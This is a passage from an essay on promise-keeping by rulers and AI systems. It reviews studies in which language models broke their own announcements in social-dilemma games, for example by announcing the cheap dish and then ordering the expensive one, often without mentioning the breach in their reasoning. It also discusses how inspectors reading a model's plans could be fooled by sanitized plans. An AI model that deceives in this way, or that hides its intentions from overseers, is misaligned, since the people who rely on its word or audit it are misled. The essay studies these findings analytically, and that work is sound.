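On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of scenarios. The experimenters tested every possible announcement, including foolish ones, so an agent that ignored its own announcement would depart from it half the time when it had two choices and five times in six when it had six. Across the six games, such an agent would depart two thirds of the time on average. The announcements therefore lowered the average model's rate of departure by only about ten percentage points.

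| Model | Departed from its announcement | Departures whose reasoning never mentions the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68% | 39% |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 64% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 26% |
| Qwen3-235B | 57% | 19% |
| GPT-5-nano | 56% | 81% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 54% | 47% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29% | 59% |

GPT-5-mini departed from its announcements two thirds of the time in groups of every size, as a straightforward maximizer would if it believed the other players' announcements. Qwen3-30B appears far more faithful and never broke an announcement in Public Goods, but it may only have been repeating the number in the prompt. In Weakest Link, it also kept its announcement in more than nine out of ten cases where departing from it would have earned more and harmed nobody. In one published example, it reasons that it should keep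 its commitment to catch no fish, but its recorded choice is to catch five.

The rates also varied between games for the same model, though group size made almost no difference. In groups of three, Qwen3-235B never broke an announcement in the Volunteer's Dilemma but broke 83 per cent of its announcements in Public Goods. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite of what it had announced in every El Farol scenario, including the half in which this cost it money.

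### Who gains from a broken announcement

Many of these departures would not trouble a community with an exit guarantee. In Weakest Link, someone who has announced a high effort and then hears that a colleague will make none can avoid wasted work without hurting anyone. Shi and colleagues call a departure "win-win" if it benefits the agent without making the group worse off, and "selfish" if it benefits the agent at the group's expense. The models took 72.9 per cent of the opportunities for win-win departures and 38.4 per cent of those for selfish ones. They also sometimes gave up money to help the group, or hurt both themselves and the group, apparently by miscalculating.

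The figure of 38.4 per cent for selfish departures, such as seizing a community's property, is an average over several games and understates the rate in some of them. In the Diner's Dilemma and Public Goods, every profitable departure harms the group, and the results for groups of three imply that the models took about 70 per cent of these opportunities in the first game and 67 per cent in the second. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B took every one, while DeepSeek v3.2 took none in the Diner's Dilemma and fewer than half in Public Goods.

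### What the reasoning mentions

Shi and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.1, read the reasoning behind 20,428 departures and score how far it acknowledged the broken announcement. In about half the cases, the reasoning never mentioned the announcement. In another 30 per cent, it noted the change in neutral terms, such as "reconsidering". It described the change as a breach or discussed the strategy behind it in only about one in six cases.

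Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem is unreflective pursuit of payoffs, which safety measures aimed at explicit deceptive reasoning may miss. The worry is reasonable, but the prompt asked only for "brief reasoning", so a consideration missing from a model's explanation may still have influenced its choice.

A model's written reasoning can also lag behind its choice. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers interrupted models at successive points in their reasoning and forced them to answer. The preferred action typically settled about halfway through. In 753 decisions where the text eventually stated a choice, the preference had almost always settled before that statement, typically by more than 500 tokens (the words and parts of words that models produce). A community would therefore learn something from reading an AI enforcer's reasoning, but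 it could not conclude that the enforcer had forgotten the exit guarantee just because the reasoning didn't mention it.

### The limits of an assigned promise

The main limit of the April experiment is that the models had not made any promise themselves. The experimenters chose the announcement and told each model in the prompt that it was the model's own, so that every model would face the same temptations. They argue that a model willing to break an assigned commitment would probably break its own too.

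Students in Vanberg's experiment kept their own promises much more often than they honoured promises somebody else had made to the same person. If models have any similar attachment to their own word, an experiment that assigns them an announcement would not reveal it. A model given an announcement is closer to a successor who learns on taking office what the founder promised.

The prompts also told the models to maximize their own payouts. A model that did so was following instructions, so the results do not show how it would weigh a promise if left to decide for itself. They are more informative about an AI enforcer whose ruler tells it to get as much as it can. In that case, an announcement alone seems to provide little protection.

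### Promises of the models' own making

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (July 2026) removed the first of these limits. Groups of five models played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, saw the others' announcements and then chose its action. Afterwards it learned what everyone had done and rated its trust in each of the others. The models were still instructed to maximize payouts.

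The table shows how often each model broke its announcement when all five players were copies of it.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| El Farol Bar | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| Public Goods | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Weakest Link | 15% | 0% | 25% |

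The figures of 0 and 98.6 per cent come from different models, Claude in Weakest Link and Llama in El Farol, although the paper's summary presents them as the range of a single model. Each model still varied widely, so a model's record in one kind of interaction is weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

All five copies of Claude announced and made the maximum effort in Weakest Link, but this perfect record is less impressive than it looks, because none could have earned more by doing less while the others kept their word. Players benefit from honesty once everyone expects it, as in the assurance games that Frank's critics discuss. Keeping an exit guarantee brings no such benefit on the day of departure.

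The Diner's Dilemma resembles the exit game more closely. With five players, each gets $3 if all order the cheap dish and $2 if all order the expensive one, but a player who alone orders the expensive dish gets $6.80. GPT-5.2 typically announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, so everyone ended with $2. Llama broke its announcements just as often, but it announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, which earned everyone almost $3. A community would benefit from a ruler that broke its word in this way, so a count of broken announcements is a poor measure of how badly a model treats others.

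Honesty can be equally unhelpful to the group. In the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, every copy of Claude broke its announcement. In the second round only 6 per cent did, and the rate stayed below 30 per cent after that. The copies had learned to announce their orders accurately, but they kept ordering the expensive dish and earning $2 each. In Public Goods, however, Claude became both more honest and more generous. Its payoffs imply that by the last round each copy was contributing about two of its five tokens on average, while GPT-5.2 had learned to announce truthfully that it would contribute almost nothing.

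These improvements came after the models had seen one another's behaviour, so they may reflect concern for reputation, which a ruler with no one left to deal with could ignore. In the first round, which gives a better idea of what happens without a record, between 89 and 100 per cent of announcements in Public Goods were false. The prompts did not say how many rounds there would be, so the experiment can't show whether the models would have started breaking their word again in a round they knew to be the last.

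The models also chose at the same time, so a model could not know whether anyone had relied on its announcement. A ruler, by contrast, decides after the community has invested. Someone who minds betraying actual trust more than making a false statement might therefore behave better in the exit game than in this experiment.

### Trusting the wrong partner

Shi and colleagues also mixed different models in the same group. When one Llama agent dined with four Claude agents and announced its order first, it earned an average of $0.02 a round, while each of the others earned $2.62. With four GPT-5.2 agents, it earned $0.82 and they each earned $2.37. The Llama agent did even worse when it announced last, after hearing all the others.

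Shi and colleagues' explanation is that Llama acts as though announcements were binding, while the other two models act as though they were cheap talk, which anyone may ignore. If they are right, a community whose model negotiated with a ruler's model could lose its property because one model acted as though a "guarantee" were binding and the other did not.

Llama's losses are clear, but the reason for them is less certain. Among its own copies, Llama ordered the cheap dish even though the others had announced the expensive one, so it can't simply have been following announcements. It may just be more inclined to order cheaply. Llama also didn't always lose. Shi and colleagues report that when they put two Llama agents in a group with three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned more than the others.

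### Whether an inspector could see it coming

In the conditions with the most deception, the models' private plans had already described more than 90 per cent of the broken announcements, so an observer who read the plans could have foreseen most of these breaches. For instance, a model would write that it intended to announce the cheap dish and order the expensive one, and then do so.

Suppose an inspector reads every plan and trusts a model only if its announcement matches the plan. The published results show how often this inspector would have trusted models that later kept their announcements and models that later broke them. In the exit game, promise-keeping is advantageous if the inspector trusts the models that keep their announcements more than twice as often as the models that break them.

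| Model and game | Trusted among those who kept their word | Trusted among those who broke it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Public Goods | 95% | 8% | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Tragedy of the Commons | 80% | 11% | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Volunteer's Dilemma | 97% | 56% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2, Volunteer's Dilemma | 74% | 96% | 0.8 |

The ratio is above two in 12 of the 17 combinations of model and game with any broken announcements. None of the human players or contestants was nearly this readable, so in this respect the results are encouraging for communities that have to deal with machines.

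These results come from unusually favourable conditions, though. The models were promised that nobody else would see their plans, so they had no reason to disguise them. A ruler who expected inspectors could train its AI enforcer to write harmless plans, or show the inspectors only some of them. The prompt for the final choice also included a reminder of each model's plan, which probably made the model more likely to carry it out.

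When GPT-5.2 broke its announcements in the Volunteer's Dilemma, its plans showed the breach in only 4.5 per cent of cases. It mostly planned to do what it announced, then chose differently after hearing from the other players. Even an honest inspection of its plans would therefore have missed most of the breaches. McClennen's naive ruler fails in the same way, by making a sincere promise without foreseeing the temptation to break it.

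An inspector who questions a model only after the event has even weaker evidence. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a guessing game in which a user asks a model to choose a number, asks it several questions and then asks what the number was. The model's answer doesn't show that it had chosen a number at the start, because the last question is new input that helps to produce the answer. Similarly, an AI enforcer that says it resolved years ago to honour the exit guarantee may be producing that resolution as it speaks. A plan it wrote down at the time would be better evidence, although Shi and colleagues warn that even a written plan may not reflect what happens inside the model.

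### What models say about decision theory

A model that accepted updateless reasoning would have a reason to keep a promise to anyone able to predict its behavior. Researchers have mostly looked for this kind of reasoning with Newcomb's problem, which is the two-box puzzle Yudkowsky and Soares use, but with the box that may hold $1,000,000 closed. Taking both boxes is the right choice under causal decision theory, while taking only the closed box, which philosophers call one-boxing, is right under evidential, functional and updateless theories.

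In December 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a paper that tested models on problems of this kind. According to the post *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, they found that models with more general ability and a better grasp of decision theory were more likely to favour one-boxing. In June 2025, jacktlab found in *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* that all the models tested favoured one-boxing.

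The first of these posts repeated the exercise with models from early 2026. It added the smoking lesion, a problem in which a hidden condition causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, while smoking itself is harmless. The models one-boxed and also chose to smoke. This combination fits functional decision theory, which takes predictions into account but not mere correlations.

These results are weak evidence that the models are updateless agents, because both problems are well known and a model may have learned the popular answers from its training text. A model can also know what a theory recommends without accepting it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports results for DTBench, a benchmark that measures the two separately. It scores models on 407 questions that have correct answers, and records how often they side with evidential decision theory on questions that don't. A model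 could answer all 407 correctly and still reason like a straightforward maximizer when it acts.

The twin prisoner's dilemma gives some idea of whether a model acts on its stated views. The model plays against an exact copy of itself, so the two will almost certainly make similar choices. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* uses a version in which each copy gets 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 points and the other loses 1. Defecting earns one point more whatever the other copy does, so causal decision theory recommends it. Someone who one-boxes in Newcomb's problem because the predictor foresees the choice should cooperate here, for much the same reason.

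In pilot tests, jacktlab found that cooperation in this game was less common than one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. This preliminary evidence suggests that a model's answer to Newcomb's problem is a weak guide to how it will handle a similar choice. jacktlab also cautions that the reasons a model gives may not be its real ones.

Even consistent one-boxing would be incomplete evidence of how a model would act in the ruler's position, because the chooser in Newcomb's problem can't see whether the million is there, while a ruler on the day of departure knows that the community has invested. The man in Parfit's hitchhiker likewise knows that he has reached town, so asking models whether they would pay the driver would be a closer test, especially if they then had to hand over something they had reason to keep.

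### Default behaviour and deliberate training

If a ruler deployed one of these models and told it to maximize the ruler's gains, a public announcement would probably not restrain it much. The evidence for this is fairly good, because the pattern appears whether the announcement was assigned or the model's own, though it has been tested only in games with imaginary money. The models' behaviour shifts so much with the situation that the result should not be treated as their fixed character.

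*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) gave 25 models the same prompt for a ten-round prisoner's dilemma without promises, and their rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent. Anthropic's models all cooperated about 70 per cent of the time, while Google's ranged from 8 to 57 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the Anthropic models tested, but when it played the Diner's Dilemma with copies of itself, it almost always made the selfish choice of ordering the expensive dish. The two games differ in wording and number of players, and such details can evidently outweigh any general inclination a model has to cooperate.

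Since the models received identical prompts, the differences between developers' models must come largely from how each developer built and trained them. None of these experiments tried to train a model to keep its word. The closest evidence comes from researchers who trained a model, Kimi K2.6, in another direction, using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, in twin prisoner's dilemmas. According to the post on Kimi, the model was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct after the training, even though that question was far more abstract than the games.

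This result suggests that training on specific choices can change a model's general outlook. That could strengthen an exit guarantee, because the effect of training on kept promises might spread beyond the cases a developer thought to include. But it could also undermine the guarantee, because a ruler could accidentally weaken an AI enforcer's respect for promises by training it on unrelated tasks.

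To find out what deliberate training can achieve, researchers would need to train copies of a model to keep promises and compare them with untrained copies, instructing both to maximize gains. The trained copies would have to write their own guarantees, see that someone had relied on them, and then be offered increasing rewards for breaking them, in situations unlike those in training. Shi and colleagues suggest simpler steps, such as penalizing broken announcements and telling models explicitly whether announcements bind. A model that kept its word only under such penalties would be no more useful to a departing community than a ruler who fears punishment, so the important test is whether it still keeps its word after the penalties stop.

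## Cases of powerful parties bound only by their word

Two kings and an AI company made promises that no court could enforce, and each promise later became burdensome to keep. Researchers can remove every penalty in an experiment and see whether people or models still keep their word, but promisers outside the laboratory have usually still had something to fear. A historical case is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the promiser had to fear.

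### John II's return to London

The English captured John II of France at Poitiers in 1356. John and Edward III ratified the treaty of Brétigny in October 1360. Under its terms, John gave up much of south-western France and promised a ransom of three million gold crowns, to be paid over several years. Edward released him after a first payment and took several dozen hostages, including two of John's sons, as security for the rest. Edward did not have to trust John very far while he held them.

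By 1363 the payments were well behind schedule. Edward had let the royal hostages move to Calais, where they could leave town for a few days at a time if they gave their word to return. John's son Louis of Anjou went to join his wife and stayed away. John sailed to England in January 1364 against the advice of his council. He died in London that April.

The traditional explanation is honour. John had founded an order of knights, the Company of the Star, whose members swore not to flee from battle, and he had fought on at Poitiers until the English captured him. Later writers credited him with saying that if good faith vanished from the rest of the world, it should still be found in kings. On this account, John was an intrinsic promise-keeper. He had not broken parole himself, but he had offered his son as security, and when his son broke parole, John took his place. This fits Liberman's view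 that people who break a promise owe some repair.

Historians have proposed several other motives. John may have wanted to renegotiate the ransom in person and free the remaining hostages. A tenth off the ransom would have saved him 300,000 crowns, and his eldest son Charles had already governed France during his first captivity. John had also vowed to go on crusade, which required peace with England and perhaps Edward's help. His first captivity had been comfortable, with hunting and feasts, and one French chronicler of the time reports a rumour that he went back to enjoy himself.

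John also had reason to fear the consequences of staying at home. Edward held Calais and the other hostages, his armies had beaten the French twice in twenty years, and an unpaid ransom gave him grounds to fight again. A straightforward maximizer in John's place might have gone to London too. John's return shows that a king could accept a large personal sacrifice to make good a broken promise, but Edward was at least as strong as he was, and a departing community is seldom as strong as the ruler it deals with.

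Honour may have held John to the settlement, but his heir, Charles, paid more slowly and never in full. War resumed in 1369, after Charles had begun to hear appeals from Edward's lands in the south-west. He argued that he still had authority there because the two sides had never exchanged the formal renunciations the treaty required.

### The Edict of Nantes and its revocation

Henry IV of France issued the Edict of Nantes in 1598 to end more than thirty years of religious war. He had led the Protestants before converting to Catholicism, and the edict granted them freedom of conscience, public worship in specified places, access to public office, and special courts with judges of both faiths. He declared the edict perpetual and irrevocable.

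Henry IV's Edict of Nantes promised Protestants toleration but gave them no right to leave France with their property. As with an exit guarantee, though, a community had to build its life under a king on the strength of his word, without knowing what a later king would do. Henry gained a great deal from the Protestants' trust. Some of their leaders had withheld troops while he was fighting Spain in 1597, and a settlement with them gave him peace at home.

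The Protestants had more than Henry's word. In a separate warrant, he let them hold well over a hundred fortified places and agreed to pay for some of the garrisons. This was external enforcement, since a king who broke the edict would have had to besiege the towns one by one. But the warrant had to be renewed every eight years, even though the promise it protected was perpetual.

Henry's son Louis XIII took the towns back by force. After a war that ended in 1622, the Protestants' only remaining major strongholds were La Rochelle and Montauban. La Rochelle surrendered in October 1628 after a siege of more than a year, during which English fleets failed to relieve it. In the Peace of Alès of 1629, Louis confirmed the right to worship but ended the Protestants' military and political privileges. He issued the terms as an act of royal grace, not as a treaty between two parties. From then on,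 the Protestants' right to worship depended largely on the king's will.

The Crown mostly left Protestant worship alone for the next thirty years. Louis XIV, Henry's grandson, confirmed the edict in 1652 and praised the Protestants for their loyalty during a recent revolt. In the 1660s, however, his officials began to read the edict as narrowly as they could, forbidding whatever it did not expressly permit. They demolished churches whose congregations could not prove their rights, and the king closed one profession after another to Protestants. From 1681, officials lodged soldiers in Protestant homes to frighten the occupants into converting.

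Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes in October 1685, saying that it no longer served a purpose because most Protestants had become Catholics. McClennen's resolute agent may sometimes abandon a plan because circumstances have changed, but Louis had used soldiers to bring about this change himself. He still had the power to keep his promise. The only things that weighed against keeping it were that he wanted a kingdom with one religion and now had few enemies able to stop him.

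A successor is not bound by a resolve he never formed, and the students in Vanberg's experiment felt little obligation to partners who had received a promise from someone else. But Louis XIV had also confirmed the Edict of Nantes in his own name. He was thirteen and surrounded by ministers who needed Protestant support, so the confirmation may have meant little to him. Having each new ruler repeat a guarantee is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Calling the edict "irrevocable" also gave little protection, because the king made the law and could in practice replace one edict with another.

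The revocation also shows how a ruler can stop people from leaving just when they most want to. Louis gave Protestant pastors who would not convert two weeks to leave. He forbade lay Protestants to leave or to send their property abroad, on pain of the galleys for men and imprisonment for women. Three years earlier he had annulled sales of property that Protestants made in the year before they emigrated, so a family could not prepare to leave by quietly selling its land.

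Perhaps 150,000 to 200,000 people escaped anyway, often with the help of guides, sailors and guards who took bribes. Most left much of their property behind. Louis's order to close the border depended on the people who enforced it, and a ruler with AI enforcers might not have that weakness. A community that plans to emigrate if toleration fails needs a separate guarantee that it can leave, and needs some of its property abroad before the ruler's attitude changes.

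### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A company has less power than a king, but it can also make a promise that nobody can enforce. In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) published version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a plan for preventing its AI models from causing catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths. The policy sorted models into safety levels and set out the safeguards required for each. Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay new models "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures", and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In version 2.1, Anthropic (2025) still called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

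Anthropic gained from this promise well before it had to keep it. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company's response to the British government, described the pledge as perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and the ideas helped shape early AI laws. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the critic Oliver Habryka, who recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast. Habryka thinks this belief gave them social licence to work at a company that was racing to build powerful AI.

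Unlike Ulysses tied to the mast, Anthropic could release itself from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of the company's governing bodies, as long as it published the change first. The 2023 version also had an escape clause for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes how the second version widened this clause to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protections. The main outside pressure on Anthropic to keep its word was the embarrassment of breaking it in front of staff, governments and people who had taken the pledge seriously.

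By early 2026 the pledge was likely to become very hard to keep. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewriting of the policy, writes that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. The old policy seemed to require protection against state-backed hackers at that point. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time except by pausing development, potentially for years, or by restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar.

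In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It places the strongest safeguards among the recommendations and adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams.

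| If safeguards are inadequate and ... | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause or delay | Delay, but only while it believes the lead is significant |
| every competitor with such a model can show strong safety | Pause or delay | Delay until it matches them |
| careless competitors are close behind | Pause or delay, unless an escape clause applies | No promise to delay |

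Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also found that it could not tell clearly from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Governments had also moved slowly. Karnofsky adds that rigid promises can commit a company to the wrong precautions, and Williams and Freund note that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold requiring burdensome precautions.

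Mowshowitz accepts that a pause might have made no sense and credits Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, but he still thinks it broke promises people had relied on. Habryka thinks the company should never have published a policy so unworkable, was right to abandon it, and should be held accountable for breaking its word. Mowshowitz also recalls that Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, rebuked someone who doubted that the policy said when the company would pause. After the change, Hubinger maintained that he had claimed only that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move.

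Karnofsky replies that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, but he accepts that people could easily think it was a binding commitment and that the company was responsible for that impression. Williams and Freund were less troubled than other critics, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They prefer an honest account of what the company will do to a promise it would not keep.

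Some of Anthropic's reasons rested more on new information than others. The risk that competitors would rush ahead was known from the start. Karnofsky quotes a discussion of it by METR, with which he developed the idea of such policies in 2023, and says that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery either. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others proceed without strong protections, "has not yet arisen". The difficulty of interpreting the tests looks more like new information. But uncertainty about a model's danger could equally be a reason for caution, and Anthropic treated it as one in 2025, when it added safeguards without being sure a model needed them.

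In terms of the exit game, Anthropic withdrew its guarantee after the investment but before the day of departure. This was better than keeping quiet until that day, but people who had already taken jobs at the company or defended it in public could not take back the work or support they had given.

Nine months later, Anthropic held back a model without having promised to. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company postponed the release to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the delay could last longer if progress was unsatisfactory by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

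The delay may show real concern about safety, which a company can have without any pledge. But it also had advantages for Anthropic. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news, at a time of mounting criticism from the AI safety community. Amodei announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay that also proposed principles for AI legislation. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself. A six-week delay that pleased investors does not clearly meet that test.

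The new policy relies more on public goals, which Anthropic sets and grades itself. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it met one of these goals nearly three months early by building an automated system to find ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. That is mildly reassuring about the company's diligence, but it had no strong motive to abandon this goal. Anthropic also lists three further versions of the policy between February and the end of May 2026.

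### A developer's promise to its own AI systems

Anthropic's critics could compare one version of the policy with the next. An AI system that receives a promise from its developer may be unable to make such a comparison, because the developer chooses what it reads and can place it in invented situations. In 2026 Forethought published *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*, which aims to make a developer's promises believable to systems it wholly controls, so that humans and AI systems with different aims might make deals that benefit both.

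Developers routinely deceive models to test them. Suppose a model receives 999 fake offers for every sincere one and can't tell them apart. It should put the chance that an offer is sincere at one in a thousand, even if the developer always honours the sincere ones. The developer therefore needs a way to mark sincere offers as well as honour them.

Forethought proposes a pair of markers called honesty tags. An AI developer would promise never to lie intentionally in any statement between them. It would train its models to recognise the tags, strip them from outside users' input, and let only a few administrators use them. A compliance officer would review every use each quarter and publish a report, and staff could expose violations without fear of retaliation.

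The policy has two exceptions. A model's pretraining text may contain the tags next to false statements, because it would include real discussions of the policy. A developer that could not filter out the tags might also have to test a model with false statements between them, but it would first have to train that model not to trust the tags. Outside the tags, a developer could still deceive models for research. But if it had made a model unaware of the policy or confused about it, it would promise not to deceive that model with false offers of cooperation, with a similar exception for testing.

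None of this gives the model independent evidence, since the developer could fake the reports as well. Forethought answers that an early, public policy would leave a long record of online discussion, and that an advanced model might be able to tell real discussion from invented text or might doubt that a company would bother to fake so much. This could raise the model's estimate without making it certain, and in the exit game an estimate above one half was enough. Publishing a coded fingerprint of the tags would let a model check that they were genuine without revealing them to everyone. But the model would probably need an outside tool for this, and the developer could fake the tool's output.

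Forethought calls the draft a rough research note and doesn't specify how a company could change the policy or which parts it would be most firmly committed to, but strongly recommends that any real policy specify both. Anthropic's experience suggests that these details matter at least as much as the wording of the promise, because a developer that can revise the policy at will can withdraw it just when honesty goes against its interests.

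The draft's provision on compensation has a similar weakness. The developer would say that it intends to compensate AI systems harmed by helping it, especially those it had deceived, if it could do so without significantly harming its other interests. It would store the models so that it could pay them later. But large debts are the most likely to harm its other interests, so the condition would tend to excuse the developer when it owes the most. Forethought mentions in a note that a company could sign a contract to pay penalties for violations. A contract enforceable by an outside party would be easier to believe, and the model would then be relying partly on that party.

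### Telling honour from prudence

Observers cannot see why a ruler keeps a promise, and one who keeps it out of fear has good reason to call it honour. Suppose half of all rulers would keep a costly promise from honour alone, while the rest keep one only when it suits them. If outside pressure is strong enough to make the second group keep such promises 80 per cent of the time, then seeing a ruler keep one raises the chance that he is honourable only from 50 to 56 per cent. If the pressure is so weak that they keep only 10 per cent, the chance rises to 91 per cent. John II's return is closer to the first, weaker kind of evidence, because there was an English army across the Channel.

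A broken promise is not conclusive evidence about character either. The promiser may have been reluctant to break its word, but not reluctant enough to keep it on that occasion. Anthropic's leaders, for example, may have minded going back on the pledge and still thought that keeping it would make the world less safe.

Famous cases can't be counted to estimate how often rulers keep their word. Chroniclers remembered John because kings rarely go back to prison, and the revocation of the Edict of Nantes is famous for the suffering it caused. A ruler who quietly let a community leave would probably have attracted less attention. Selected cases are more useful for testing general claims, and the Edict of Nantes is enough to refute the idea that a solemn declaration of permanence protects people by itself.

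The edict's history also shows the risk of relying on a good record. After 1629 the Protestants had no fortresses, yet the Crown let them worship in relative peace for three decades. For much of that time France was at war with Catholic Spain and needed Protestant allies abroad, and the young Louis XIV needed loyal subjects during the revolts at home. An observer in 1655 could not have told whether the Crown was keeping its word without being forced to or because it needed Protestant support, and could have found out only once that need ended.

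## Building promise-keeping into an AI that carries out a ruler's orders

Louis XIV could not fully close his borders to fleeing Protestants because he depended on guards who could be bribed. AI enforcers would remove this limit on a ruler's power unless someone had built them to refuse certain orders. Building them to refuse could be a remedy that doesn't depend on the ruler's character. On the day of departure, the ruler may still want the community's property and order its seizure, but an AI enforcer built this way will not carry out the order.

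In the exit game, such an enforcer removes the outcome that gives the ruler 6. The ruler then gets 4 whether or not it is honourable or resolute, and a community that knows how the enforcer will behave can safely invest. The ruler also benefits, because it would otherwise get 2.

An AI of this kind has to hold the ruler to his promise, which is different from keeping its own. The dispute over whether an AI could be honourable is about the AI's own promises. An AI with a strong sense of honour that had promised the ruler complete obedience would seize the property if he ordered it to. An AI that had made no promises could still protect the community by refusing orders that break the ruler's guarantee. The finding that language models often fail to act as they announced is therefore only indirect evidence about how well they could hold a ruler to his promise.

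### From law-following to treaty-following AI

The idea began with proposals for law-following AI. The main one, by O'Keefe and colleagues, calls for AI agents that are loyal to the people they serve but "refuse to take actions that violate applicable legal duties" (quoted in Maas and Olasunkanmi, *Treaty-Following AI*, 2025). O'Keefe and colleagues think this is especially needed when AI agents take over the work of government officials.

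Without such a limit, AI agents would lack the scruples and fear of prosecution that lead some human officials to refuse bad orders. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which machines asked to cheat on delegated tasks complied much more often than humans did.

Their own proposal applies the idea to agreements between states. Two or more states agree on a treaty, and each builds its AI agents to follow instructions unless doing so would breach it. The agents are not parties to the treaty and have no obligations under it, but its terms limit what they will do. In the simplest version, a language model reasons in writing before it acts. It looks for provisions that the order might breach, considers the plausible readings of each, and consults the rulings of any arbitration body. It then estimates how likely the act is to be a breach, and refuses if the risk is above an agreed level.

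An exit guarantee is usually a promise to subjects, and law-following AI is not enough to protect it because the ruler makes the law. An enforcer that followed French law in 1685 would have followed the revocation of the Edict of Nantes. Treaty-following AI avoids this problem if neither side can amend the designated text alone. An exit guarantee needs the same protection, even if no court would call it a treaty.

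### A promise made before the machines arrive

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a similar problem between countries: how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them as independent states. A rival that doesn't believe this may attack before the United States gets the technology, which would be bad for both. The rival is in the community's position, except that it can start a war and the community usually can't.

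They identify two problems that also affect exit guarantees. The power-shift problem is that a promise made today has to hold when the promiser is much stronger. A ruler's good behaviour while it depends on soldiers and lenders is weak evidence of how it will behave when it needs neither, and a fine that would ruin it now may be trivial once machines have multiplied its income. The type-shift problem is that the promiser's aims can change, either because new people take office or because power changes the people already there. Even a ruler that sincerely means to keep its word may therefore be unable to guarantee that it will.

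A ruler can't solve either problem by making a large sacrifice to signal honesty. In the exit game, a ruler that means to keep its word would give up at most 2 to win the community's trust, because trust raises its payoff from 2 to 4. A ruler that means to seize would give up as much as 4. The dishonest ruler is therefore willing to sacrifice more than the honest one, and Patell and Guest reach the same conclusion about states on their way to dominance. A ruler that spends a fortune on research into treaty-following AI shows only that it wants people to trust it, which is true of honest and dishonest rulers alike.

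In their formal model, an aggressive state keeps its promise only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as great as the benefit of domination. Because it is hard to create a penalty that large, they also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which make the harmful act very difficult or impossible. A country could build AI systems that lack the dangerous capabilities, or systems that have them but refuse to use them, even when the operator asks. Only refusal is much use for an exit guarantee, because an enforcer that can police a territory would almost certainly be able to seize property in it.

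The enforcer's refusal can protect the community only if five steps succeed. Someone has to write the guarantee in a form the enforcer can apply, and train the enforcer to follow it. The community has to be able to check that this has been done. The guarantee then has to survive the ruler's attempts to remove it and the arrival of newer models. If these steps are independent and the community has no other protection, each needs about an 87 per cent chance of success for the overall chance to reach one half.

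### Writing a guarantee that a machine can apply

A community that wants to leave needs more than protection from robbery. Somebody also has to open the gate, transfer the titles and release the bank accounts. An enforcer that only refuses wrongful orders could leave the gate shut. The text should therefore tell the enforcer to open the gate when the community asks, without waiting for the ruler's order.

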